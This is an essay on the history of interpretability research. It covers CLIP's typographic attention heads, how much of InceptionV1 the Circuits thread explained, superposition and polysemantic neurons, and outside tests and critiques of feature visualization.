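In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced where information about written words appears in newer versions of CLIP, in which the image side is also a transformer. They trained simple classifiers on every layer to predict either the object in an image or a misleading word printed over it. Information about the object built up gradually, but information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. A small number of attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions, brought it in.

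The researchers switched off the heads they had identified, at most about a tenth of the total. This raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on images from 100 ImageNet categories that contained misleading text, and lowered it by less than one point on the ordinary images. When they instead adjusted how much these heads drew on the image, the influence of the printed word rose and fell accordingly.

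In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November 2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues found such heads without using labelled images. In their best result, average accuracy across five CLIP models rose from 45.6% to 82.4% on one set of attacks and fell by one point on ordinary photographs.

These results suggest that CLIP processes written words and objects partly separately and combines them late. That would resemble the two pathways of InceptionV1's dog-head circuit. But RN50x4 is built differently from the models in these experiments, and nobody has shown that its Spider-Man neuron combines pictures and words this way.

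### What the catalogue left out

The CLIP work relied on four of the seven kinds of evidence that *Zoom In* had listed for a neuron's meaning: optimized images, dataset examples, artificial images such as printed words, and the neuron's use later in the model. It explained little about how the weights produce the response, which the team had worked out for the curve detectors. For the multimodal neurons, the team described only the last convolutional layer and what follows it. This left unexplained how the network gets from strokes to letters, from letters to the word "spider", and from there to the neuron that also responds to a man in a red costume.

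Goh and colleagues also found it hard to make feature visualization work on the largest CLIP models, and did not know why. OpenAI published optimized images and dataset examples for every neuron in RN50x4, along with the model's weights, and invited other researchers to continue the work. It acknowledged that its own investigation was far from complete.

The clearest gap was a neuron for San Francisco, which the team looked for and did not find. CLIP could often tell when the team's own photographs were taken in the city, and could sometimes identify the neighbourhood, such as Twin Peaks. But it did not seem to represent the city as a sum of simpler concepts, such as "California" and "city", the way it represented jealousy as success plus grumpiness.

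OpenAI suggested that the information about San Francisco might lie in a direction across many neurons, or in "some other more complex manifold", meaning a curved surface in the space of possible activations. A direction would fit the definition of a feature in *Zoom In*, but someone could label every neuron in the layer correctly and still not find the direction for San Francisco. A curved surface would be a bigger problem, because that definition would not cover it.

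## 2021: how much of InceptionV1 had been explained when the work stopped

The last article in the Circuits thread came out on 8 April 2021, a month after the CLIP research. In his 2020 talk, Olah had estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. He added that no one yet understood any non-trivial neural network.

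If "early vision" meant the first five layers, the team felt it understood about 845 of their 1,056 neurons (80%) and more than 2,000 neurons in later layers. Outsiders had little chance to check the later ones, because the published taxonomy stopped at the fifth layer. A year later, *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reported that the team still had no full taxonomy for mixed4a, the sixth layer.

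| Level of study | Neurons | Share of 10,000 | Share of the 5,808 in the main layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood "quite well", by Olah's estimate | about 3,000 | 30% | 52% |
| In the published taxonomy | 1,056 | 11% | 18% |
| In the curve and high-low frequency families | 25 | 0.25% | 0.4% |
| Photographs sorted by hand over the whole range of activations | 1 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

The levels differ greatly in depth, since many neurons in the taxonomy got only a few minutes of attention. Counting the earlier neurons that feed the curve detectors could raise the 25 to a few hundred. Coverage was even smaller when measured by weights, since the hand-built curve circuit had about 50,000 parameters, less than 1% of the network's 6.8 million.

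### Articles that never appeared

Two planned articles, a third on curves that was going to compare models and one on dogs' heads, appear neither in Distill's index of the thread nor among the ten papers in ML Anthology's *Distill 2021*. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues also promised broad overviews of all the features they understood, but the only one published covered the first five layers.

Other plans lapsed. *Visualizing Weights* left some methods for tracing effects through several layers to "a future article". *Zoom In* looked forward to contributions from Stefan Sietzen, a member of the discussion channel, but he is not among the thread's authors. The team did keep its promise to explain how high-low frequency detectors help build boundary detectors.

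The project was meant to be a group effort. By January 2021, according to *Curve Circuits*, the discussion channel had more than 600 members, about twice as many as when Olah gave his talk. But the thread credits only nine authors. Seven of them wrote most of it, and the other two wrote a code notebook for one article.

### How long the rest would have taken

The ten curve neurons took the team months instead of the expected week. To estimate roughly how long the whole network would take at that pace, suppose the work took one person three months, although several people contributed, and count only the 5,808 neurons in the main layers. Suppose also that a whole family takes as long as a single neuron, since its members are nearly copies of one another.

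The saving depends on family size. The middle row of the table assumes families of ten in the first five layers, where rotated copies are common, and mirrored pairs in the later layers.

| Assumed families | Separate cases to study | At three months each | At one week each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,808 | 1,452 person-years | 112 person-years |
| Tens in the first five layers, then pairs | 2,482 | 621 person-years | 48 person-years |
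| Tens throughout | 581 | 145 person-years | 11 person-years |

In the middle case, the ten or so researchers working on circuits in 2020 would need 62 years at the pace of the curve work, or about five years at the pace the team had originally expected. Symmetry reduces the work less than the curve detectors might suggest, because 82% of the neurons are in the later layers. Of the 2,482 cases, 2,376 are mirrored pairs.

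Repeated patterns in the network could make the work faster. Olah and colleagues found families of neurons whose members differ in colour as late as the seventh or eighth layer, and pairs of dog-head detectors for short and long snouts. Patterns in the weights also recur at different sizes. Small curve detectors combine into a small circle detector in much the same way as large ones combine into a large circle detector two layers later. The team could also reuse the tools it had built for the curve detectors.

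The calculation leaves out the time needed to find the families, which would slow the work down. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are an even harder problem. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a researcher faces 25 possible connections and can't consider them separately.

Two further ideas for saving labour would mostly have helped with other networks. Olah and colleagues hoped that designs with more built-in symmetry might make early vision another ten times easier to understand, but InceptionV1's design was already fixed. Goh had unpublished work on studying the differences between networks so that researchers would not have to start from scratch with each new model, though they would still need one well-understood network for comparison.

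### What a glance leaves out

In the team's experience, an optimized image and a page of dataset examples usually showed a family's main function within seconds. The team had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first sight and spent months on the details, but it did not think every family needed that much time. At five minutes per neuron, one person could look at all 5,808 in about 12 working weeks.

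The curve detectors support this reply to some extent, since none of the later experiments contradicted the original label. But the team had chosen them partly because curves are easy to define and draw. A quick look at other neurons can mislead, as it would have with one of CLIP's Africa neurons.

Labeling a neuron correctly does not explain its weights. The team usually looked at the largest weights and stopped when continuing became impractical. Voss and colleagues thought that "a very important and subtle story" might lie in the small weights, because some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

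Small weights can matter if there are enough of them. A curve neuron has 6,400 incoming weights. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of them are 1, the other 6,350 are either 0.02 or -0.02, and every input is 1. The large weights contribute 50. If all the small ones are positive, they contribute 127. If their signs are random, they nearly cancel out, and their sum is typically about 1.6 above or below zero. The 50 largest weights are the same in both cases, so studying them alone can't show how much the small ones contribute.

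Voss and colleagues saw some hope in networks with few connections, which would have fewer small weights to explain. OpenAI researchers later tried this with language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training them with most weights forced to zero. But in 2021 it was uncertain whether findings from such networks would apply to ordinary ones like InceptionV1.

### The search for larger structures

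The thread's last three articles, published between February and April 2021, went beyond single neurons and their immediate connections. *Branch Specialization* compares most of the earlier work to an anatomy of "tiny little veins" and asks whether networks also have anything like organs.

#### Weights across several layers

*Visualizing Weights* is mainly about methods. One of them extends the multiplication that the team used to skip bottlenecks, and applies it to successive layers. If neuron $a$ affects neuron $c$ through several neurons $b$ in between, the expanded weight from $a$ to $c$ is

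$$E_{a \to c} = \sum_b w_{a \to b}\, w_{b \to c}$$

Expanded weights can reveal a simple function behind a complicated set of connections. For instance, neuron 208 of mixed3b combines many detectors that contrast colour with black and white. Its expanded weights show that together they detect an absence of colour in the centre.

The formula ignores ReLU, however, which makes it misleading for boundary detectors. In a made-up example, a neuron for fine texture excites one high-low frequency detector with a weight of 2 and inhibits its mirror image with a weight of −2. A boundary detector receives input from both with a weight of 1. The expanded weight is (2 × 1) + (−2 × 1) = 0, so the texture seems to have no effect on the boundary detector. In the real computation, ReLU turns the inhibited detector's −2 into 0, so the boundary detector receives only the other detector's 2 and fires.

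Another option is to reduce the weights to a few factors, as the team did for the high-low frequency detectors. But each neuron or family then has its own factors, which makes it hard to combine the results into an explanation of the whole network.

#### Branches with specialities

Voss, Goh and colleagues found that related features tend to gather in the same branch of a "mixed" layer. All 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b, for example, are in its five-by-five branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If features landed in branches at random, each would have a one-in-five chance of ending up there. The probability for all 30 would be less than

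$$\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^{30} \approx 10^{-21}$$

The larger five-by-five grids may not fully explain where the curve detectors form, because the five-by-five branch of mixed3a, the layer before, specialises in colour and has no curve detectors, although other branches of mixed3a have plenty. The researchers suggested that training reinforces an early tendency. Once the first part of a branch has some features useful for curves, the second part can form curve detectors more easily, and training then favours more such features in the first part.

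They also found signs of similar divisions in layers without branches. In the first two layers of InceptionV1, neurons that detect colour tend to connect to different neurons from those that detect black-and-white edges. The next strongest division seemed to be by spatial frequency. This suggested that a first layer with four branches would separate frequencies as well as colours, and a small network the team trained seemed to do so. The evidence from later layers is less consistent. In the later layers of AlexNet, which also has branches, the team saw only small clusters and was not confident they were more than noise.

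#### Bands in the last layer

*Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1 and several other networks. The weights vary with height but hardly from left to right. Ludwig Schubert found the stripes by accident and took them for a bug.

The researchers suspected that the stripes preserve information about vertical position, which the network loses when it next averages each neuron over the whole image. They tested this by training several versions of a simplified network. When they rotated all the training images by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical, so the cause lay in the photographs and not in a programming error. When they removed the averaging step, the stripes disappeared.

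A third version averaged only from left to right, which kept the vertical positions. As expected, the stripes disappeared from the last layer, but the researchers were surprised that they remained clear in the layer before it. They repeated the first two tests on InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. Rotating the images had the expected effect in all three, but VGG19 kept its stripes even without the averaging step.

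These experiments provide stronger evidence of cause than most of the team's work on individual neurons, because researchers changed the training conditions and observed the result. But while the stripes may show how the last layer keeps track of height, they do not show what any of its 1,024 neurons detects. Knowing a branch's speciality helps a researcher find the curve detectors but does not explain how they work.

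Petrov, Voss and colleagues called the small scale of circuits research one of its major limitations. They also wrote that people who really understood neural networks should be able to design better ones, and that it was unclear whether interpretability had yet had any significant success in doing so. They made no recommendation about the stripes themselves.

### No way to tell when the job was done

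Olah thought that showing that people could fully understand even one network would "profoundly change dialogue" about neural networks. But the project had no agreed measure of how much of InceptionV1's behaviour it had explained. Other interpretability researchers had the same problem. Olah and colleagues compared interpretability to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as a field without a paradigm, where researchers do not agree on what to study or which methods to use.

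Counting neurons doesn't solve the problem, because a label can be correct and still account for little of what a neuron does. A more direct test would be to replace a group of neurons with a copy built from the explanation. If $A$ stands for the network's accuracy, one possible score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{copy}} - A_{\text{removed}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{removed}}}$$

Suppose, with made-up figures, that the original network gets 70% of images right, removing a family of neurons lowers this to 68%, and inserting the copy raises it to 69.5%. The copy has recovered 1.5 of the 2 lost points, so it scores 75%. Comparing the copy only with the original would overstate how well the copy works, because the network does almost as well without those neurons.

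This test requires an explanation precise enough to compute with. The hand-built curve circuit was that precise, but a label such as "dog snout" doesn't specify how strongly a neuron should fire for a given image. Even if the explanation of each part scored well, the explanation of the whole network might not. If copies of twelve successive layers each preserved 95% of the relevant information, and the losses compounded, only about 54% would remain.

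### Departures and Distill's hiatus

By the time most of these articles came out, the team was breaking up. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI's *Organizational update* announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving to start a new project with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". Olah announced that he was leaving too, and he soon turned to studying language models.

Five of the thread's nine articles appeared after this announcement, but at least some of them reported older work. For example, Olah showed the hand-built curve detectors in his 2020 talk, months before *Curve Circuits* described them.

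Distill (2021), the journal that published the thread, then announced on 2 July that it would take a year's hiatus, which might become indefinite. Its editors were volunteers, and several had burned out. They had often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early article. They thought the main obstacle to producing more such articles was the effort and the rare mix of scientific and design skills required. Critics also complained that the journal published too many articles by its own editors.

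Distill said that existing threads could continue to add articles during its hiatus, but nobody added any to the Circuits thread. Its index page still describes the thread as "a living document" with more articles to come.

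## 2022: an explanation of neurons that respond to unrelated things

The Circuits thread stopped with one problem that more time and staff would not have solved: some neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. In 2020 Olah and colleagues had suggested why such neurons form, but nobody had shown that a neural network could work that way. In September 2022 Olah and others at Anthropic, a company founded by Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff, published experiments on networks small enough for the researchers to observe this directly.

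The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is number 55 of mixed4e, which responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimized to activate it show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bodies, but no blend of the three, which suggests that it isn't responding to something they share, such as headlights that look like eyes. *Feature Visualization* made such neurons well known in 2017, but *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) found an earlier example in a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues. Neuroscientists use a similar term, "mixed selectivity", for brain cells.

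### Cars among the dogs

The main clue to the cause came from a circuit that begins in mixed4c. One neuron there detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its field of view with windows at the top. In the next layer, the weights spread the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly seem to detect dogs, rather than passing it to another neuron that detects only cars.

The network had already separated cars from dogs one layer earlier, so it is unlikely to mix them because it cannot separate them. Olah and colleagues called the pattern superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading the features over shared neurons. They thought this let the network save neurons for more important tasks. As long as a car and a dog rarely appear in the same place, a later layer can still distinguish them, presumably because a car activates a combination of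 dog neurons that no dog would.

The idea fitted the circuit well, but Olah and colleagues described only one example, in a few paragraphs, and reported no experiment on it.

### One weight for 25 connections

Polysemantic neurons are a much bigger problem for reading weights than for labelling neurons. Someone can label neuron 55 "cat faces, cat legs, car fronts". But if two neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them combines all 25 possible connections between those meanings.

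In a made-up example, neuron A fires with a strength of 1 for both cat faces and cars. A later neuron, which detects cat heads, has a weight of 2 to A, so cars excite it too. The network can correct this with neuron B, which fires for cars and boats and has a weight of −2. A cat then contributes 2, and a car contributes 2 − 2 = 0. Anyone who reads the weights one at a time will find that cars excite the cat detector through A and that boats inhibit it through B. But B cancels the excitation from cars, and the inhibition from boats may be only a side effect of that correction.

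*Zoom In*'s formula for the connection between two features, $u W v^\top$, would give each of the 25 connections its own number, because it adds up the weights over all the neurons that carry each feature. But it requires the directions $u$ and $v$, which nobody knew. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote in Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* that all the circuit analysis in the original thread was possible only because the weights happened to connect neurons that were not polysemantic.

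### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues used no images. They made up lists of features and trained a small network to squeeze each list into fewer numbers and then recover it. The list $x$ has $n$ entries, one per feature, and the compressed version has only $m$ numbers, or dimensions. The network computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

where column $W_i$ of the table $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of constants. Written out for a single feature, the output is

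$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The first term is the feature itself. The sum is interference from other features, and it is zero if all the directions are at right angles to one another. But in $m$ dimensions there can be only $m$ such directions.

The researchers varied two properties of the features. Sparsity, $S$, is the probability that a feature is absent, in which case its value is 0. Otherwise its value is a random number between 0 and 1. Many visual features are sparse, since most places in most photographs do not contain a dog's head. Importance, $I_i$, is how much an error on feature $i$ counts in training, which minimises

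$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Floppy ears, for example, should be very important to a classifier that has to tell 120 breeds of dog apart.

Without ReLU, a network never gains by storing more than $m$ features, so it keeps the $m$ most important ones and drops the rest. With ReLU, storing more can help, because ReLU removes negative interference with absent features.

The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, with $W = (1, 0)$, or represent both in opposite directions, with $W = (1, -1)$. Let $p = 1 - S$ be the probability that a feature is present.

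- **Dropping a feature.** The best the network can do for the missing feature is to guess its average value, $p/2$. The expected squared error is $p/3 - p^2/4$.
- **Opposite directions.** With no constants, the network makes no error when only one feature is present. When both are, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The expected squared error is $p^2/3$.

The second arrangement is better whenever $p$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. If both features are always present, it is four times worse (0.333 against 0.083). If each is present 10% of the time, it is about nine times better (0.003 against 0.031).

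Elhage and colleagues made the same kind of comparison over a range of sparsity and importance, then trained networks to see which arrangement they learned. The networks roughly followed the calculation and switched abruptly from one arrangement to another, which the researchers compared to a phase change, like water turning to ice. In a larger network with 20 features and five dimensions, each of the five most important features had its own dimension when the features were always present. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions, and eventually all the features did.

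### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with five features and two dimensions, so the feature directions can be drawn on paper. When all the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

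In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If each has a length of 1, the interference is cos 72° ≈ 0.31 between neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 between features that are not neighbours. The table shows what the network would output for features with a value of 1, leaving out the constants.

| Features present | Features 1 to 5 before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 |
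| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, ReLU removes the two large negative values, leaving only a faint false signal for each neighbour. Adding a negative constant before ReLU can remove these signals too. If the constant is −0.45 and the directions are lengthened so that their squared length is 1.45, the output is exactly 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. But weaker features then come out too weak; 0.5, for instance, becomes 0.28.

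The errors are worse when two features are present at once. When features 1 and 3 are both present, the strongest output is for feature 2, which is absent. The constant makes this worse because it removes the remaining signal for features 1 and 3 but not the false signal for feature 2.

This arrangement is worthwhile only if such combinations are rare. If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are present in about 8% of cases. If each is present 1% of the time, this falls to about 0.1%. Training minimises the average error, and when such combinations are rare, representing three extra features lowers that average despite an occasional large error.

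Layers in real networks have far more room. An $m$-dimensional space can hold at most $m$ directions that are all at right angles to each other, but the number that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $m$. In mixed4e, which has 832 neurons, two randomly chosen directions typically overlap by about 0.03, a tenth of the overlap between neighbours in the pentagon.

The basic model only stores features, whereas a layer of InceptionV1 also has to compute with them. The researchers trained another small network to output the absolute value of each feature. This network also handled more features than it could have if each neuron served only one, and it had both clean and polysemantic neurons, as InceptionV1 does. The researchers suggested that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron.

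### What the theory implies for InceptionV1

If the theory is right, neurons are the wrong units to list. A neuron labelled "dog snout" might also carry a small part of the car feature, and someone could label all 5,808 neurons in the main layers without listing the network's features. Olah's estimate that the team understood about 3,000 neurons would then be a poor measure of how much of the network it had explained. Elhage and colleagues listed as an open question how much of a model someone understands if they understand its interpretable neurons and the rest are polysemantic.

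Researchers also didn't know how many features there were to find. The mathematics allows for far more features than neurons but doesn't determine how many a trained network has. The definition of a feature was unsettled too. Elhage and colleagues wanted "cat" and "car" to count as features but not "cat or car", and provisionally defined a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron. They admitted that this was slightly circular. It also can't be checked on InceptionV1 alone, since it refers to larger networks.

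The theory may explain why the team did so well with the early layers. In InceptionV1, the share of neurons that are polysemantic rises with depth. Later features are sparser, since floppy ears appear in fewer photographs than edges do, and sparser features should share neurons more. Elhage and colleagues counted this rise as support for the theory, though they gave no figures. The support is fairly weak, because people may also find it harder to see what an abstract feature's examples have in common, which would make some later neurons look polysemantic when they respond to only one feature.

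The two main ways forward were to train networks without superposition or to find the feature directions after training. In the toy model, the first took only a penalty on activity in the compressed layer, though the network then recovered its input less accurately. InceptionV1 was already trained, so explaining it required the second approach, for which sparse autoencoders later became the usual tool. Elhage and colleagues warned that researchers taking this approach would not know how many features to look for, whereas they would if each feature had its own neuron.

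### Other explanations

The toy model shows that superposition can produce polysemantic neurons. The simplest other cause is that the features do not line up with the neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, notes that this can happen even when there are as many neurons as features. Suppose one neuron computes cat + car and another computes cat − car. Both respond to two unrelated things, but adding their values gives twice the cat feature, and subtracting the second from the first gives twice the car feature, with no interference. A researcher would still have to find the right combinations, but no more of them than there are neurons. This example ignores ReLU, which would turn the second neuron's negative values into zero and so gives networks a reason to line features up with neurons.

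Polysemantic neurons can also form by accident, even in a network with at least as many neurons as features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on such networks. Training starts from random weights, and by chance the same neuron may be the best starting point for two features. Noise, or a penalty that favours sparse activity, can then keep both features on that neuron even though other neurons are free. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated this in simplified settings and observed it in trained models.

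A third possibility is that noise during training leads a network to store each feature in several neurons. Some networks are trained with dropout, which switches off neurons at random, so a feature that depends on a single neuron would often be lost. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that dropout reduced the estimated number of features in small networks by up to half. Backup copies take up space, so a network can have neurons with many meanings and still represent fewer features in total.

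These causes can operate together. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studied a different toy model, in which features compete for a limited number of dimensions, and broadly agreed with Elhage and colleagues about when features share dimensions. It also acknowledged that polysemantic neurons have other causes.

The "conjoined" neurons in CLIP, such as the one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, fit the theory less well. Under the theory, features can share a neuron to save space if they are unlikely to occur together, even if they don't resemble one another. If the Philadelphia neuron generalised from the shared spelling, its meanings are related. But among about 2,560 neurons, a few striking examples could also be coincidence.

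Any of these causes could explain neuron 55. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* requires evidence for superposition in the strict sense that the feature directions are not at right angles and that a stated method can recover the features from the activations. Recovering more features than there are neurons would establish the stronger claim that the network stores more features than it can keep separate. No collection of neuron labels can establish this. The car circuit is better evidence than neuron 55 because it shows a feature losing its dedicated neuron, but it doesn't show that mixed4d had too few neurons to keep its features separate.

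### Tests on adversarial examples

Researchers found an indirect way to test the theory on image networks. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier get it wrong. Superposition would make such images easier to create. If 100 features each overlapped with the "dog" feature by 0.1, for example, raising one of them by 0.05 would add only 0.005 to "dog", but raising all 100 by that amount would add 0.5. Ordinary photographs almost never contain that combination, so training would have done little to guard against it.

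Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection between superposition and vulnerability to attack in both directions, using toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They first made the features sparser, which increased superposition. The models generally became easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability when the features formed opposite pairs. They then trained models on attacked inputs, a standard defence called adversarial training, and this reduced superposition. In one pair of models, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the undefended model.

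They next tested ResNet18, an image classifier from 2015, using versions trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes. Nobody could count its features directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders to rebuild its activations from a fixed number of features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more resistant networks more accurately, as expected if those networks had less superposition. Strong attacks also activated more features than ordinary images did. In the last of the network's four main stages, the average rose from 126 to 351.

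Gorton and Lewis could not directly reduce superposition in ResNet18 to see whether the network became harder to attack, so in a real network they tested only whether making it harder to attack reduced superposition. They used reconstruction error as a measure of superposition because they could not think of anything else that would lower the error. But adversarial training changes a network in many ways, and it might also make the activations simpler and therefore easier to reconstruct. Attacks also increased the number of active features, but this has two possible explanations. Attacks may exploit interference, or they may produce unusual activations that an autoencoder trained on ordinary images needs more features to describe. Gorton and Lewis concluded that superposition was a major factor but that they could not measure how much it contributed.

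Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, directly controlled the amount of sharing. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and put a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer has two dimensions, the ten categories have to overlap, much like the five features in the pentagon. The last layer's weights give the direction of each category, so no autoencoder is needed to find it.

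In one attack, which made the network label a truck as a car, the altered pixels also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The researchers compared such side effects with those predicted from the overlaps between categories. The correlation was 0.89 when the network had two dimensions for representing the categories, and 0.16 when it had ten, enough for each category to have its own. Some of this result follows from the arithmetic of the last layer, because an attack that moves along one category's direction must also affect the categories that overlap with it. But the attack changes the pixels, many layers earlier, so the prediction could still have failed.

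The narrow layer was artificial and lowered the network's accuracy, which was 58.7% with two dimensions and 89.3% with ten. But the researchers found a similar pattern without it when they strengthened weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, which made the network use fewer dimensions. They claimed only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and that other causes exist. Their test concerns categories at the output, whereas most of the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 are in earlier layers. InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons before its 1,000 category scores, so the categories alone would not force it to share dimensions there.

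Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They estimated the number of features from how a sparse autoencoder divides a layer's activity. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activity, the effective number of features is

$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Four features with equal shares of the activity count as 4. If one has 97% and the others have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition, and a value above 1 means that features have to share neurons.

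When they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to resist adversarial attacks, $F$ fell by up to half in the early layers but rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. The deep layers showed no such rise in a version of the network a quarter as wide. Across their experiments, adversarial training tended to add features when the network was large for its task and to remove them when the task was hard or the network small. This could be consistent with the results of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18 classified images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories instead of CIFAR-10's ten. The findings do rule out the simple prediction that networks always become more resistant by reducing superposition.

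Bereska and colleagues warned that $F$ depends on the size and settings of the autoencoder, because a larger one may split a broad feature into several narrow ones. They recommended using $F$ to compare networks measured in the same way, not as a literal count of the features in one network.

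## 2021 to 2024: outside tests of whether the pictures explain the neurons

The team had found polysemantic neurons in its own work and discussed them openly. Researchers outside the project had more basic doubts. They suspected that the published neurons were the best-looking ones, and that single neurons might matter little to a network. Others argued that image classifiers mostly recognise textures. Roland Zimmermann, Wieland Brendel and others in Tübingen then tested whether the pictures help people predict what a neuron will do.

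### Whether single neurons matter

In 2018, the year Olah began tracing circuits, a group at DeepMind switched off neurons one at a time to see how much damage this did. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, first measured how strongly each neuron favours one category:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

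Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the category that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 9 for beagles and 1 for everything else scores 0.8.

Removing selective neurons did no more harm than removing unselective ones in three networks, including a 50-layer ImageNet classifier. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, more selective neurons tended to matter less (correlation −0.428), mostly because of the early layers. The researchers warned that optimizing images for single neurons might therefore be misleading.

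This result is less relevant to InceptionV1's curve detectors than it may seem. A curve detector fires for clocks, cups and wheels, so it scores low on this measure even if it responds only to curves. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for categories, not features. They also found that batch normalization, a training technique that rescales each neuron's activity, makes neurons less selective. InceptionV1 predates the technique, so its neurons may be more selective than the ones they studied.

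Another limitation of switching off a neuron in a finished network is that the network learned to work with that neuron present. To find out whether networks need category-selective neurons at all, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, discouraged selectivity during training. One network's accuracy rose by more than two percentage points. In another, they cut selectivity by more than half with no loss of accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about two points. So networks can do without category-selective neurons, but InceptionV1 may still use the ones it has.

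In October 2020, the same two researchers proposed a direct test of curve detectors in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020). The first experiment would remove neurons that respond to curves and check whether accuracy on images of round objects falls in proportion to how selective each neuron is. The second would remove a direction, or combination of several neurons, that also represents curves. If this reduced accuracy more, the network would be relying more on the combination than on single neurons. Olah's removal of the detector for right-facing dogs resembled the first experiment but did not include this comparison.

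### Hand-picked examples

Leavitt and Morcos also thought the field trusted attractive pictures too much, and advised researchers to "question their 'wow'". One example is a neuron that responds to random static. The average of many images of static is plain grey, and a method that searches for the neuron's ideal image may produce a grey square, which looks nothing like static.

They listed the Olah group's work among studies that relied only on pictures or other qualitative evidence. This was unfair to the work on curve detectors, since the team had published measured responses to drawn curves four months earlier, but it was more accurate for the many neurons the team had examined only briefly.

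Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, renewed the criticism in a 2023 series of blog posts, which he discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). Casper compared the clear images at the top of *Feature Visualization* with arbitrary ones from a deep layer of a later Inception network, which were much harder to read. A network contains so many neurons and weights that someone who looks long enough will find a few that seem to form a sensible circuit. Casper thought *Zoom In* had presented such cases without allowing for how many the team had examined.

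Casper accepted that the curve work left little room for doubt, but objected that detecting curves is a simple task and that explaining it took a lot of work by experts. He wanted researchers to compare interpretability methods on practical tasks, such as predicting how a network will handle new inputs or replacing it with a simpler program.

The team's taxonomy of every neuron in the first five layers partly addresses this, but it did not cover deep layers like the one Casper looked at.

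According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), recent research on mechanisms meets Leavitt and Morcos's demands better than older work did, but its hypotheses are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

### Texture and shape

The texture argument is about what a classifier relies on, regardless of which neurons it has. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave a standard ResNet-50 a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Its top prediction was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%. People usually classify such pictures by shape. The same network design learned to rely on shape when the researchers trained it on images with altered textures.

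The test became a standard benchmark of 1,280 images. If $n_s$ is the number of images that a network labels by shape and $n_t$ the number it labels by texture, its shape bias is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

If a network labeled 300 images by shape, 700 by texture and 280 by neither, its shape bias would be 30%, because the formula excludes the last 280.

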